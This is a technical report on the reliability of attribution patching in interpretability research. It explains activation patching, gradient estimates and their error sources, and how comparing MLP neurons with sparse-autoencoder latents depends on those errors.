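# Reliability of attribution patching for comparing neurons with sparse-autoencoder latents

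## Activation patching, its gradient estimate, and the two kinds of unit

In activation patching, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, overwrites one internal value with the value it took on a different input, lets the computation finish, and records how much the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient instead of running the network with the overwritten value. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts. Researchers mostly use them to find the few parts, among thousands or billions, that a given behaviour depends on.

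The networks in this report are transformer language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each candidate for the next token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Any intermediate number or vector the model computes is called an activation.

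### Patching one activation

A much-studied test case is indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes with "Mary". The contrasting prompt, called the corrupted prompt, replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the correct completion becomes "John". The two prompts share their grammar, names and topic. Components that recognise English or predict a name at the end behave the same way on both, so patching activations from one prompt into the other isolates the components that track who gave the bag.

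*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. The second runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. The third repeats the second, but overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. If the answer shifts from "John" towards "Mary", that activation carries information about the recipient.

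The usual measure of how far a patch swings the output towards the clean answer is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda divide the change in this quantity by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean answer completely. Other output metrics are the probability of the right answer and its logarithm. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because it is close to a linear function of what the layers write into the residual stream. Probability is not close to linear, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log probability changes little once the right answer is already the most likely. One flaw of the logit difference is that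 a patch that merely damages the model will lower the corrupted answer's logit and so look like a partial success.

The choice of contrasting prompt also affects the results. Some early work corrupted the input by adding random noise to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) instead of swapping a name. On a factual-recall task in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching MLP layers gave peak effects two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend swapping tokens instead.

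Patching can also run in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the first direction denoising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. If an output needs both part A and part B, corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the answer, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong. If either part is enough by itself, the pattern reverses. Nanda's write-up uses denoising. Two later works important for neurons and autoencoders use noising: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

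One notation covers both directions. Call the thing that the researcher patches a unit; let $a$ be its activation in the run being altered, and $a+\delta$ its value in the other run, so that $\delta$ is the patch step. Let $M$ be the output metric as a function of that one activation, with the prompt and everything else that feeds into the computation held fixed. The exact effect, in the form that Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give it, is

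$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

This is an isolated effect, meaning the effect of patching one unit alone. Patching several units together gives a joint effect, which may differ from the sum of their isolated effects.

Measuring each exact effect takes one forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. This is manageable for a few dozen layers but impractical for small units, because there are so many of them. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a large DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Measuring all their effects would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

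### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a straight line. The gradient $\nabla M$ measures how fast the metric changes as the activation starts to move away from $a$. Multiply that rate by the distance the patch would move it, and the result is an estimate of the effect:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M \cdot \delta.$$

Suppose a hypothetical unit has an activation of 1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 3.0 on the clean one, with a gradient of 0.2 at the corrupted value. The estimate is 0.2 × (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.4. If an actual patch raises the logit difference by 0.5, the approximation error (the exact effect minus the estimate) is 0.1. When the activation is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the method multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each coordinate and adds up the products.

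Attribution patching is faster because it uses backpropagation. A single backward pass gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation, and two forward passes give the clean and corrupted values, so three passes produce an estimate for every unit. Nanda calculates the speed-up for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Exact patching of each head at each position needs 120,000 forward passes. The estimate takes about as long as four forward passes, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so it is 30,000 times faster. The same model has 256 times as many MLP neurons as heads, so the speed-up for neurons is 256 times larger.

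Nanda developed the method at Anthropic and credits much of it to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, his teammates at the time. Kramár and colleagues trace the same first-order expansion to earlier work, from 2016 and 2017, on reducing the computation that image networks need. Engineers used it there to estimate which parts of a network they could remove without harm.

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a replacement for exact patching. Researchers would rank all units by the estimate, then check the top of the list with exact patches. An unimportant unit with a high score (a false positive) wastes one check. Nanda thought false negatives were much worse, because a unit with a large exact effect that the estimate ranks low is never checked.

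Because the estimate is linear, he expected it to work for small changes and mislead for large ones. In his experiments on GPT-2 Small, it was indeed poor for whole residual-stream vectors and for the output of the first MLP layer, but good for other layers' outputs and for attention heads. He attributed part of the error to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Changing the vector's length but not its direction therefore has no effect, so the gradient along the vector is zero. A patch that replaces the whole vector can have a large component in that direction, which the estimate misses. He also expected poor estimates where several features must change together to have an effect, since a gradient measures the effect of changing one thing at a time; where a crucial attention weight starts very close to 0 or 1; and in early layers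 whose influence passes through many later stages.

His guesses about neurons are mixed. He guessed that attribution patching would work badly on circuits that depend heavily on MLPs, particularly when a few MLPs matter a lot, but would work well for small, targeted patches, such as the output of one important neuron. He called the whole list "wild speculations".

### Neurons

An MLP layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector. Its value before the nonlinearity is the pre-activation, and its value afterwards is the post-activation. (Many recent models also multiply each coordinate by a second, gating value.) Kramár and colleagues point out that an exact patch gives the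 same result with either value, but that the post-activation works better for the gradient estimate because there is one fewer nonlinear step between it and the output.

Papers use the word "neuron" differently, and the difference matters. Marks and colleagues use it for any coordinate of a layer's vector, including coordinates of an MLP's output, which have no nonlinearity of their own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish the MLP's hidden activations from its outputs and treat them as alternative choices of unit. In this report, a neuron is always a coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer.

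Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model itself, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds in several unrelated contexts. Knowing that such a neuron matters therefore tells us little about what it contributes. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) summarises a common explanation called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

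### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it, after the language model is finished, to rebuild one layer's activation vector $x$ from a short list of ingredients. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an encoder and a decoder do this in two steps:

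$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$, and nearly all its entries are zero on any given token. Each entry $f_i$ is an SAE latent (many papers call it a feature) and has a fixed direction $v_i$, a column of the decoder matrix. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a constant. A set of units into which a layer's activation divides is loosely called a basis, though the latents are not one in the mathematical sense because they outnumber the dimensions of the space.

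The function $\sigma$ is the selection rule, which decides which latents are active. The original choice was ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, together with a training penalty on the sum of the latents' values. That penalty makes the latents sparse but also shrinks the ones that survive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest; with it they trained an SAE of 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Llama Scope* (2024) applies TopK to Llama-3.1-8B, and its SAEs supply the latents in the main experiments of Arora and colleagues. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$:

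$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a hybrid that selects the largest values across a whole batch of training samples, then switches to a fixed JumpReLU threshold when the SAE is in use.

A unit's activation function affects how a patch changes its value. A neuron's post-activation varies continuously with its input. A JumpReLU latent is either zero or above its threshold $\theta$, so its value jumps by more than $\theta$ when a patch switches it on. A TopK latent can switch off because another latent grew, even if its own input hardly changed.

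No SAE rebuilds the activation perfectly. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstruction from their largest SAE into GPT-4 in place of the real activation, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. An analysis that ran the model on reconstructions would therefore be studying a different and weaker model. Marks and colleagues avoid this by keeping the remainder:

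$$x = \sum_i f_i\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

The reconstruction error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. Adding it back to the SAE's reconstruction gives exactly $x$, so the model's output does not change. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. They score and patch it as one more unit, but concede that it can't be compared fairly with a single neuron because it is a whole vector.

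With the error term in place, the estimate for a latent takes the same form as the estimate for a neuron. Consider an SAE trained on the output of an MLP, next to the neurons of that same MLP. Changing latent $i$ by $\delta$ moves the output vector by $\delta v_i$. Changing neuron $j$ by $\delta$ moves it by $\delta w_j$, where $w_j$ is the neuron's column in the MLP's second matrix. Everything downstream is the same network in both cases, and both estimates come from the same gradient at $x$:

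$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{latent}} = \delta\,(v_i \cdot \nabla_x M), \qquad \hat{\Delta}_{\text{neuron}} = \delta\,(w_j \cdot \nabla_x M).$$

So if the estimate is better for one kind of unit than for the other, the cause in this simple case must be the size and direction of the changes that the patches make to the vector. Many comparisons are more complicated. Some compare SAE latents on the residual stream with neurons inside the MLPs, and some trace effects through an encoder, where the selection rule adds curvature. Zhang and Wang identify the encoder as an extra source of curvature but leave measuring its size to future work.

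### Why compare them, and how

Whether SAEs are worth training is a practical question. Training takes compute, each model and layer of interest needs its own SAE, and SAEs leave an error term that nobody can interpret. There is less reason to train them if a few hundred neurons account for a behaviour as well as a few hundred latents do. But if a behaviour involves thousands of neurons and only dozens of latents, an explanation in neurons may be too long for anyone to read. The literature has not settled the question. *Sparse Feature Circuits* favoured latents, and the subtitle of *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) calls features "Better Analytical Lenses than Neurons". Arora and colleagues then reported that neurons can match latents. In November 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* built on native neurons, while *Representational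 Atoms in Neural Networks* found that learned features are more distinguishable from one another than neurons are, but that neither is distinguishable enough.

The number of units is a reason for all such work to use gradient estimates. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 239,616 MLP neurons by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Arora and colleagues score units on 300 pairs of prompts for each task. Patching every Gemma neuron exactly on 300 pairs would take about 72 million forward passes, even if each pass patched a neuron at all token positions together. There are more latents than neurons in total, but far fewer need testing, because a latent that has the same value on both prompts (usually zero) has a patch step of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example with a nonzero score, using SAEs on Gemma's residual stream.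 Patching that many latents exactly would still take millions of passes for 300 pairs.

The usual comparison goes like this, with details from Marks and colleagues and from Arora and colleagues, who reused the former's benchmark:

1. Choose a task with paired prompts. Theirs is subject–verb agreement: after "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse.
2. Score every unit in one basis by attribution patching or a refinement of it, and average the scores over the training pairs.
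3. Keep the $K$ units with the highest scores. This set is the circuit, $C$.
4. Ablate all the other units, which here means fixing each at its average value over a dataset, and run the model on held-out prompts.
5. Compute the faithfulness of the circuit, repeat for many values of $K$, and plot the curve. Then do the same for the other basis.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives step 4. Write $m(C)$ for the average metric with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ for the full model's average and $m(\varnothing)$ for the average with every unit ablated. Then

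$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5, or 0.8. Both groups also compute the same ratio for everything outside the circuit, a test that Arora and colleagues call completeness. This ratio should be near 0, because a circuit that contains all the relevant units leaves none outside it. Judged by faithfulness, the better basis is the one that approaches 1 at the smaller $K$.

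The procedure uses the gradient only in step 2. Steps 4 and 5 run the real model, so the faithfulness figure is correct for whichever set of units is tested. But that set is selected using the gradient estimate, which scores each unit's effect in isolation. If the estimate ranks an important neuron 5,000th, that neuron is missing from every circuit of fewer than 5,000 neurons, and the neuron curve rises later than it could have. The same can happen to latents. If these errors affected both curves equally, the comparison might still be valid. But the two kinds of unit change differently under a patch, so the errors may not be equal, and a gap between the curves could come from the scoring method as easily as from the units. The reliability of the comparison therefore depends on whether the estimate's errors differ enough between neurons and latents to change which basis looks better.

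## Where the approximation error comes from

The gradient estimate would be exact if the output metric were a linear function of the patched activation. But softmax, the MLPs' activation functions and layer normalisation all make the metric's slope change as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang use Taylor's theorem to split the resulting error into two parts:

$$E = \Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

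### The quadratic term and the remainder

The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric $M$ at the starting value $a$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how fast the slope along coordinate $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ moves. Multiplying by $\delta$ on both sides gives one number, the curvature along the patch step. A neuron or an SAE latent has a single coordinate, so its $H$ is an ordinary second derivative and the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,\delta^2$. The remainder $\Phi$ contains all terms of third order and above.

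The factor of one half comes from following the metric along the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$. Let $g(t) = M(a+t\delta)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The exact effect is $g(1)-g(0)$ and the estimate is $g'(0)$. The difference between them is

$$E = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,g''(t)\,dt, \qquad g''(t) = \delta^{\mathsf T} H(a+t\delta)\,\delta.$$

If the curvature is constant along the line, this integral equals $\tfrac{1}{2}g''(0)$, which is the quadratic term. The remainder $\Phi$ accounts for any change in curvature. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance, then $|\Phi| \le L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$.

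Doubling the patch step therefore doubles the estimate but quadruples the quadratic error. For the earlier hypothetical unit, moving the activation from 1.0 to 3.0 gave an estimate of 0.4 and an error of 0.1, or 25% of the estimate. If the whole error is quadratic, the second derivative is 0.05. Moving the activation from 1.0 to only 2.0 would then give an estimate of 0.2 and an error of 0.025 (12.5%), while moving it to 5.0 would give an estimate of 0.8 and an error of 0.4 (50%). The exact effect is above the estimate when the curvature is positive and below it when the curvature is negative.

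The derivation holds only if the metric is smooth along the patch step. GeLU, SiLU and softmax are smooth, and layer normalisation is smooth except where its input has zero variance. ReLU has a kink at zero and JumpReLU is discontinuous at its threshold, so the cubic bound doesn't apply when a patch moves a pre-activation in an SAE's encoder across its threshold.

Zhang and Wang also tested the bound on real models. They measured the Hessian at three points along the patch step for every attention head on 20 prompts, and used the largest change to estimate $L_3$. The bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, and the GPT-2 failures were concentrated in the first layer. The failures mean that curvature in that layer changes faster than three measurements can capture. They don't contradict the theorem, because missing a sharp change makes the estimate of $L_3$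 too low.

Attribution patching fails completely when the metric is the KL divergence (a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the unpatched model's output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative. It therefore starts at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, so attribution patching gives every unit a score of zero. The entire effect comes from the terms that the estimate leaves out.

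### A score for unreliable estimates

Computing the quadratic term doesn't require patching anything. It takes a second backward pass through the gradient calculation, and the whole computation costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang divide the term by the estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}.$$

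A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the score's name. The hypothetical unit above scores 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. At a score of 1, the quadratic term is as large as the estimate, so it could double the effect or cancel it. Above 1, it could reverse the sign. The remainder determines how closely the score follows the actual relative error. Zhang and Wang prove that $|E|/|\hat{\Delta}|$ differs from $\tilde{R}$ by at most $\alpha\tilde{R}$, where $\alpha = L_3\|\delta\|^3 / (3\,|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|)$ is the ratio of the cubic bound to the quadratic term.

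On 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score detected bad estimates (those with relative errors above 50%) with an AUC of 0.70. This means that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, so a flagged estimate is about twice as likely to be bad as one chosen at random. A flag is useful for deciding what to check with an exact patch, but it isn't grounds for discarding a unit.

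Much of the weakness seems to come from very small effects. When Zhang and Wang grouped components into quartiles by the size of the patch step or of the exact effect, the AUC was above 0.97 in every quartile except the lowest. Relative error is a poor measure for tiny effects because dividing by a number close to zero inflates harmless discrepancies. A harder problem is that the threshold doesn't carry over well. In another experiment in the same paper, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components on Pythia-410M, and they don't reconcile this with the 40%. The score also uses the Hessian only at the starting value, so it can miss curvature further along the patch step.

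### Curvature downstream and curvature at the unit

The curvature could come from the patched unit's own nonlinearity or from the network after it. Only some units have a nonlinearity of their own. The output of an attention head, a neuron's post-activation and an SAE latent's decoder direction all enter the residual stream through linear operations, so all their curvature arises downstream. A neuron's pre-activation $z$ first passes through the activation function $f$. If $G$ stands for everything after $f$, then $M(z) = G(f(z))$, and differentiating twice gives

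$$M''(z) = G''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2 + G'(f(z))\,f''(z).$$

The $G''$ term is curvature from the downstream network. The $f''$ term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by the slope of the metric downstream.

Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative with $f''(z)$ for neurons in three model families. The full second derivative was between 2 and 66 times larger, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimate by adding $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\,\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%, far larger than those of the uncorrected estimate. They conclude that the dominant error comes from the network's response to the patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component.

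For pre-activations, that conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The local quantity they tested is $f''$ alone, without the factor $G'$ that converts a change in the neuron into a change in the metric. Because $G'$ varies widely between neurons, the correlation could be close to zero even if local curvature caused most of the error. Their own measurements suggest that it does. Their median error on Pythia-410M is 35% for pre-activations and 4% for post-activations. An exact patch has the same effect on either side of the activation function, and the downstream network is identical, so the difference must come almost entirely from $f$.

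The downstream explanation is well founded for units that enter the residual stream linearly. For these units, the amount of network downstream should matter. It does in GPT-2 Small, where the median estimate of $L_3$ for attention heads falls steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B doesn't show this trend, and its medians stay low throughout except for occasional spikes in particular layers.

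### Which nonlinearities are responsible

Researchers suspected early on that layer normalisation contributed to the error. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by replacing each normalisation layer in GPT-2 with a linear operation that divides by a fixed number, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The resulting version of GPT-2 Small predicts text almost as well as the original. They compared attribution patching with exact patching on 480 indirect-object prompts, in the original model, the version without normalisation, and a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to give poor estimates.

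Removing layer normalisation did not make the estimate more accurate. The average improvement per layer over the control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, where a positive number means a smaller error. The removal had clearly worked, because the average error of another linear approximation fell from 49% to exactly zero. That approximation estimates each head's direct contribution to the logits, and its only source of error is the final normalisation layer. Baroni and colleagues infer that other nonlinearities limit attribution patching. The test covers a single small model and a single kind of activation, and fine-tuning may have changed the rest of the network in ways that offset a gain. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with layer normalisation being the main source of the error.

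An older test suggests that large errors can also occur without MLPs. Syed and colleagues studied a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, completing Python documentation strings. They patched edges, which are the connections from one component's output to a later component's input, and plotted the estimates against the exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531 and an $R^2$ of 0.27.

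The slope of 0.531 is shallow because the points are scattered. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the estimates and the exact effects had nearly the same standard deviation. The slope is therefore no evidence that attribution patching generally makes edges look twice as important as they are, which is how Syed and colleagues interpret it.

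For each outlier edge, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the metric at each step. The curves bent downwards, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope overshot the final value. Their further examples all involve edges from the model's token and position embeddings. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input, since no real token corresponds to it. Nanda offers a similar explanation for the poor estimates at the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which appears to act as an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the layer's output is probably more discrete than continuous, and a gradient predicts jumps between discrete values poorly.

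### Larger components have larger errors

The approximation error is much larger for large components than for small ones. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median relative error of 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream. The figures for GPT-2 Small were similar, at 5.1% and 42.1%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median was 5.4% for heads and 45.6% for the outputs of whole MLP layers.

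The Taylor expansion gives a reason. Suppose a change to the residual stream is the sum of several smaller changes, $\delta = \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n$. The estimates for the parts add up exactly to the estimate for the whole, because the estimate is linear. The quadratic errors do not:

$$\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta = \sum_i \delta_i^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta_i + \sum_{i \ne j} \delta_i^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta_j.$$

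If ten changes of equal size all point the same way, patching them together gives ten times the estimate of one change and a hundred times its quadratic error, so the relative error is ten times larger. This is an extreme case, because real changes point in different directions and the cross terms in the quadratic error can partly cancel. The same cross terms appear when a researcher patches several units of one layer together, which is one reason the joint effect can differ from the sum of the isolated effects.

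Whether a patch step is large depends on the model. Nanda notes that, because of layer normalisation, later layers respond to a change according to its size relative to the rest of the residual stream. The measurements are consistent with this. The typical patch step for a head was 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2 Small, yet the median error was only slightly higher in Gemma. Raw step length is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless the comparison stays within one model and one layer.

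A median over all heads also understates the problem, because most heads have almost no effect on a given task. Zhang and Wang also measured the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects across the model. They tested five models on each task. The error was 15 to 22% on indirect object identification and 42 to 69% on factual completion (prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in"). This gap may have little to do with factual recall, because the prompts were also corrupted differently. The corrupted factual prompts replace one token with a random one from the vocabulary, which probably changes the activations more than the usual name swap does.

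The quadratic term is also not always the main part of the error for these important heads. Adding it to the estimate cut the median error over all Pythia-410M heads from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the top-five error on factual completion fell only from 69% to 66%. On indirect object identification in the same model, adding it more than doubled the top-five error, from 22% to 47%, because the patch steps were too large for the curvature at the starting point to give a good estimate.

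### A misranked attention head

Such an error can substantially change a head's rank. Zhang and Wang ranked GPT-2 Small's 144 heads by their average effect over 50 indirect-object prompts. Exact patching gave L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) an effect of 0.765 and ranked it 7th, while attribution patching gave it 0.174 and ranked it 27th.

The quadratic term for this head is about 0.230, which gives a reliability score of 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. The remaining gap to the exact value is 0.361, so the higher-order remainder is larger than the quadratic term. The original estimate's error was 3.4 times the estimate, so the score correctly flagged the head but greatly understated the error. Zhang and Wang attribute the error to the large change in this head's activation when the names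 are swapped, and report that attribution patching tends to underestimate other heads with large activations too.

A researcher who kept the 20 heads with the highest estimates would recover 19 of the true top 20. The missing head would be L4H11, the seventh most important in the model for this task, and it would still be missing if the researcher kept the top 26 estimates.

Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily fix such a mistake. In a small illustration on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The errors on a given prompt tended to share a sign, and each component's error tended to recur from one prompt to the next. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would shrink random errors, but not an error that recurs with the same sign. A shift shared by every component is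 less harmful because it leaves the order of signed effects unchanged. It can still change a ranking of units by absolute value, by making small negative effects look smaller and small positive ones look larger, or the reverse.

### Agreement can differ between models

Good agreement in one model does not guarantee good agreement in a similar one. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two kinds of patching in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. Both models take camera images and a written instruction and generate movements. They altered the instructions in several ways, such as using synonyms, reversing directions like "left" and "right", naming absent objects or deleting the text. They then patched clean activations into the altered runs at the output of each layer's self-attention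 block, in the part of the model that generates movements. They measured the error in the predicted movement relative to a recorded demonstration, computing estimates for every layer and exact effects for a selection of layers.

In GR00T N1.7, the estimates followed the exact effects closely. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well the points fit a straight line, was 0.946, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, was 0.972. In π0.5, the two correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

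Reversed directions caused some of the worst failures. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching measured effects between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the direction prompts raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 but left the Pearson correlation at 0.097, so these prompts explain only part of the disagreement. The estimates were also too small in most layers, especially early ones.

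Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the estimate is less accurate in early layers because more nonlinear steps lie between them and the output, and that the direction prompts may trigger a threshold or saturation effect. They did not isolate the cause. The two models differ in how they feed language into their movement-generating modules, but also in many other ways. These modules are unlike ordinary language models, so the correlations can't be used to predict how well the estimate will work on a model like Llama. The results show that researchers have to check the estimate against exact patches on the model they are studying.

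### Good rankings with bad magnitudes

Estimates can rank units well and still get the size of their effects badly wrong. In Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, the top-five error was 52%, yet the ranking of heads agreed with exact patching better than in any other setting where Zhang and Wang measured rank agreement. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.72, so 86% of pairs were in the right order.

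One reason is that a rank correlation is unaffected by any distortion that preserves order. Suppose three units have exact effects of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Every estimate is 50% too low, but the ranking is perfect. Curvature that reduces all large effects in a similar way would produce much the same result. Such errors don't matter to a researcher who only wants the top $K$ units, but they would mislead one who wants to say what share of the behaviour a unit accounts for, or who ranks heads and residual-stream vectors together.

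The other reason is that a correlation over all units gives little weight to the few that matter. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Moving one head from 7th to 27th place in an otherwise perfect ranking puts 20 of those pairs in the wrong order, which only lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.996. An error as serious as the one for L4H11 would therefore barely change $\tau$.

An estimate can also have a low $\tau$ but still identify the heads with the largest effects. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, $\tau$ was only 0.35, the lowest value Zhang and Wang report, but the estimate scored a perfect 1.0 for recovering the top five heads. Its mistakes were mostly in the order of heads with little effect. For choosing a circuit, the more useful test is how many of the true top $K$ units appear in the estimated top $K$, at the values of $K$ the researcher intends to use.

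## Saturated attention, cancelling effects and AtP*

A misranked head such as L4H11 could be specific to one small model. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated with exact effects in Pythia, a family of open research models, and found two recurring causes of false negatives. Some units feed into an attention weight whose gradient is almost zero. Others have large effects that nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one effect can bring the estimated total close to zero. Their method, AtP*, adds a fix for each problem to attribution patching.

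### Saturated attention

At each token position, an attention head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. An attention score is the scaled dot product of one position's query with the key of the same or an earlier position. Softmax turns the scores for one query into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at the query's position is the weighted average of the values.

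With only two keys, the weight $A$ on the first depends only on the gap $s$ between the two scores:

$$A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dA}{ds} = A(1-A).$$

At a gap of 8, the weight is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.00034. If patching the query closes the gap, the gradient estimate of the change in weight is −8 × 0.00034, or about −0.003. The weight actually falls to 0.5, a change of −0.50, so the estimate is nearly 190 times too small. This error comes from attention saturation, where the weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the score hardly move it, although a large change would.

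The same formula gives very different errors for other patches:

| Gap before the patch | Gap after the patch | Estimated change in weight | Exact change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −0.003 | −0.50 |
| 8 | −8 | −0.005 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 8 | +2.00 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

When the gap starts at 0 and the patch opens it to 8, the estimate is four times the true effect and implies an attention weight of 2.5, which is impossible because weights cannot exceed 1. So the same pair of prompts can produce a false negative in one patching direction and a false positive in the other. The estimate is reasonable when the patch is small and the weight is far from 0 and 1, as in the last row.

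A second-order correction helps little here. For the patch from 8 to 0, the quadratic term is −0.011, which only brings the estimate to −0.013. If the output metric is proportional to the attention weight, the reliability score of Zhang and Wang is 4. That is high enough to flag the first-order estimate, but the actual error is about 185 times that estimate.

Saturation occurs in real models. Kramár and colleagues gave Pythia-12B a prompt that lists the city Barcelona and asks for the country, and took their patches from a matching prompt about Beijing. Many queries and keys had estimated ranks far below their exact ranks. Patching many of these queries and keys substantially changed some attention weight, as the saturation explanation predicts.

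A score's gradient can also vanish when no weight is near 0 or 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient for any number of keys as

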